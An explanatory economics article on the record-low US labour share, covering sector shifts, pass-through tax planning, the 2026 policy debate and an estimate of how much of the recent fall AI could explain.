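The analysis also tests whether the economy has shifted towards industries that pay workers a smaller share of their income. Imagine two industries of equal size, one with a labour share of 60% and the other with 40%, so the average is 50%. If the second grows to 60% of the economy, the average falls to 48% even though neither industry's labour share has changed. If both industries stay the same size but their labour shares each fall by 2 points, the average also falls to 48%.

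The New York Fed separated these two effects for 14 broad sectors, using wages without benefits. Between 2019 and 2024, changes within sectors accounted for the whole fall, as they had after the two previous recessions. So the technology sector's growth relative to other sectors did not drive the fall up to 2024. A shift between firms in the same sector could still have contributed, for example if very profitable retailers took customers from small shops.

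### Business owners who turned wages into profits

Part of the longer decline in labor's share of income comes from tax planning. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate, which encouraged owners to run their businesses as pass-throughs, whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income.

Suppose a firm makes $1 million a year before it pays the owner who runs it. In an ordinary corporation, she faces corporate tax on profits and then personal tax on dividends, so she might take $900,000 as salary and leave $100,000 as profit. In a pass-through, she avoids the corporate tax, and by taking profit instead of salary she can avoid payroll tax too, so she might take $300,000 as salary and report $700,000 as profit. She does the same work for the same money, but labour's share of the $1 million has fallen from 90% to 30%.

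American tax rules require owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over* explains that owners have a lot of room to decide what is reasonable.

*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) calculates what the labour share would have been if businesses still took the legal forms they would have taken before 1986. This adjustment removes about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share between 1978 and 2017. It mostly affects medium-sized service firms, so manufacturing and very large, highly profitable "superstar" firms account for a larger part of the decline that remains.

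The result is plausible, given the same team's earlier evidence that about three quarters of pass-through profits depend on the owner's work. But it leaves two thirds of the decline unexplained and doesn't cover the fall since the pandemic. One can't simply add the third it explains to the third of the manufacturing decline that equity pay accounts for, because the two estimates cover different sectors and years.

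### The dispute over what the fall means

In 2026 the record lows in labor's share of income started an argument about whether capital is gaining at workers' expense. The economist Jared Bernstein, who worked in the Biden administration, thinks it is. In econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, he accepts the correction for pass-throughs but argues that the remaining decline reflects workers' weak bargaining power, the tax code and the political influence of capital. He is especially worried that the share has fallen while unemployment is low, when workers should be able to push for more. He also cites the journalist Greg Ip's calculation that hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%.

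Some conservatives worry about the decline in workers' share of income. Lincicome (2026), in *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers*, notes that the populist right gives much the same account as Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator. Lincicome, who works for the libertarian Cato Institute, puts most of the blame on government policy rather than corporations.

DiSalvo and York argue that workers' current share of income is not unprecedented. Employees received about 69% of net income in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s, and their share has now fallen back to 68.3%.

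This is accurate for employees but misleading for labour as a whole, which includes the self-employed. In the late 1940s the self-employed, many of them farmers, received another 18% of net income. Together, employees and the self-employed received about 87% then and receive 77% now. Capital's share rose from 13% in the late 1940s to 17% in 2000 and 22.6% now. At today's level of income, the increase since 2000 is worth about $1.3 trillion a year. The Tax Foundation's own figures are good evidence of a shift to capital, though a smaller one than the headlines suggest.

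Another common objection, which the economist Scott Sumner raises in a comment on *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (Tabarrok 2026), citing Rognlie's work on housing, is that much of the rise in capital income is rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. This matters for measures of the whole economy, but it can't explain the fall in the bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing.

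The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours policies to promote technology and investment, makes a different objection. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, compares how fast various kinds of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026, before adjusting for inflation:

| Kind of income | Growth, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|
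| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Rental income | 92% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long argues that shareholders haven't gained as much as people think, because company payouts grew more slowly than wages. Companies kept most of the growth in profits, which they can use for research and equipment.

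Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, so they add to shareholders' wealth even though they aren't paid out as cash income. If a company keeps $1 billion and invests it sensibly, its shares should be worth about $1 billion more. The investment may also raise wages later. On Long's numbers, profits rose 27% relative to wages.

Tabarrok, an economist who usually favours free markets, accepts that labour's share of income has fallen but denies that this means income has been transferred from workers. Total pay after inflation is higher than ever and, outside recessions, has grown fairly steadily. Labour's share reached local peaks in the recessions of 2008 and 2020, when workers were doing badly. He thinks the data are consistent with capital becoming more productive, which raises both output and wages even if most of the gain goes to capital at first.

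Tabarrok is right that workers' share of income can fall without wages falling, but his account fits the long run better than it fits 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay in American businesses rose 9.5% after inflation between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 20%. Over the last year of that period, output per hour outside farming rose 2.2% and real hourly pay fell 0.1%.

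### How much of the fall comes from AI

AI can have caused very little of the decline since 2000. The bureau's labour share was 63.9% in the first quarter of that year (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). So at least 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were gone before generative AI. In 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have mattered, the American labour share was at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis (reproduced in Jayakumar, 2026, *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*).

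The recent fall is harder to assign. Economists interviewed by Scheid blame AI for part of it, because companies are spending heavily on data centres and can delay hiring, but none of them gives a number. A simple formula helps to narrow it down:

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output prices − growth in productivity

All three are percentages, and productivity means output per hour. If a firm's prices and its output per hour each rise 2%, it takes in about 4% more per hour worked, so pay has to rise about 4% for labour's share to stay the same. The table applies the formula to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for all businesses in the second quarter of 2026.

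| | Over the past year | In the latest quarter, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +3.5% | +2.4% |
| Output prices | +4.7% | +7.4% |
| Productivity | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| Labour share | −3.3% | −6.2% |

A 3.3% fall in workers' share of income is about 1.8 percentage points. In the latest quarter, most of the fall came from prices rising faster than pay. If productivity had not grown, and pay and prices had been the same, the share would still have fallen four fifths as much. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) attributes the fall in real pay to months of oil-driven inflation, which has little to do with AI.

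Over the whole year, productivity matters more, but it grew no faster than its average since 1947, a period that includes decades when the labour share was stable because pay kept up with productivity. Growth was about 0.6 percentage points faster than between 2007 and 2019. If AI caused all of that increase and owners kept all the gains, it would explain less than a fifth of the year's fall in the labour share. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even that is too high. According to Shopifreaks' summary, he attributes most of the productivity gains to earlier automation, investment and cautious hiring after the pandemic.

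AI could also lower the labour share by holding down pay. To explain the whole 1.8-point fall this way, AI would have had to cut average pay by more than 3% in a single year. Azar and colleagues' main estimate for office-heavy industries is that pay in jobs with high exposure to AI fell 4.9% over three years relative to pay in jobs with low exposure. The effect on the average American worker's pay must be much smaller.

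The AI boom also raises the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. If pay stayed the same, each extra $100 billion a year of these profits would lower the bureau's labour share by about 0.2 percentage points. The effect could be substantial, but the formula can't separate it from inflation because part of it would appear as higher output prices.

AI may therefore explain a noticeable part of the fall since 2025, but probably not most of it. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He was more worried about the future. If a few AI companies win most of the market, he expects more income to flow to their owners, but strong competition could make AI cheap and spread the gains widely.

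### Why technical workers may do better than labour as a whole

Kling, in *Labor's "share" in a Garett Jones World*, distrusts the concept of a labour share because it ignores the difference between workers with few skills and those with very marketable ones. Suppose an economy's total income is 100, of which labour receives 50, including 2 for technical workers. If technical workers' pay rises to 3 while other workers' pay falls from 48 to 46, and total income stays the same, labour's share drops by one percentage point even though technical workers earn 50% more.

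Highly paid engineers often work for firms that pull the labour share down. Suppose a software company produces $1 million of value per employee and pays each one $350,000, so labour gets 35%. A car wash produces $60,000 per worker and pays $42,000, so labour gets 70%. If the software company grows and the car wash shrinks, the labour share falls and average pay rises. The software company has $650,000 per employee left after pay and the car wash has $18,000, which helps explain why the owners of software companies get so rich.

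Ip's article, whose subheading Jayakumar quotes, describes the money as going to companies, "their top employees and shareholders". Technical workers with equity can be both top employees and shareholders. Sumner similarly suspects that inequality is rising more because the top 1% of earners are taking a larger share of labour income than because capital is taking more from labour.

This advantage lasts only while engineers stay scarce, and graduates who can't get a first job in software gain nothing from the profits of the companies they hoped to join.
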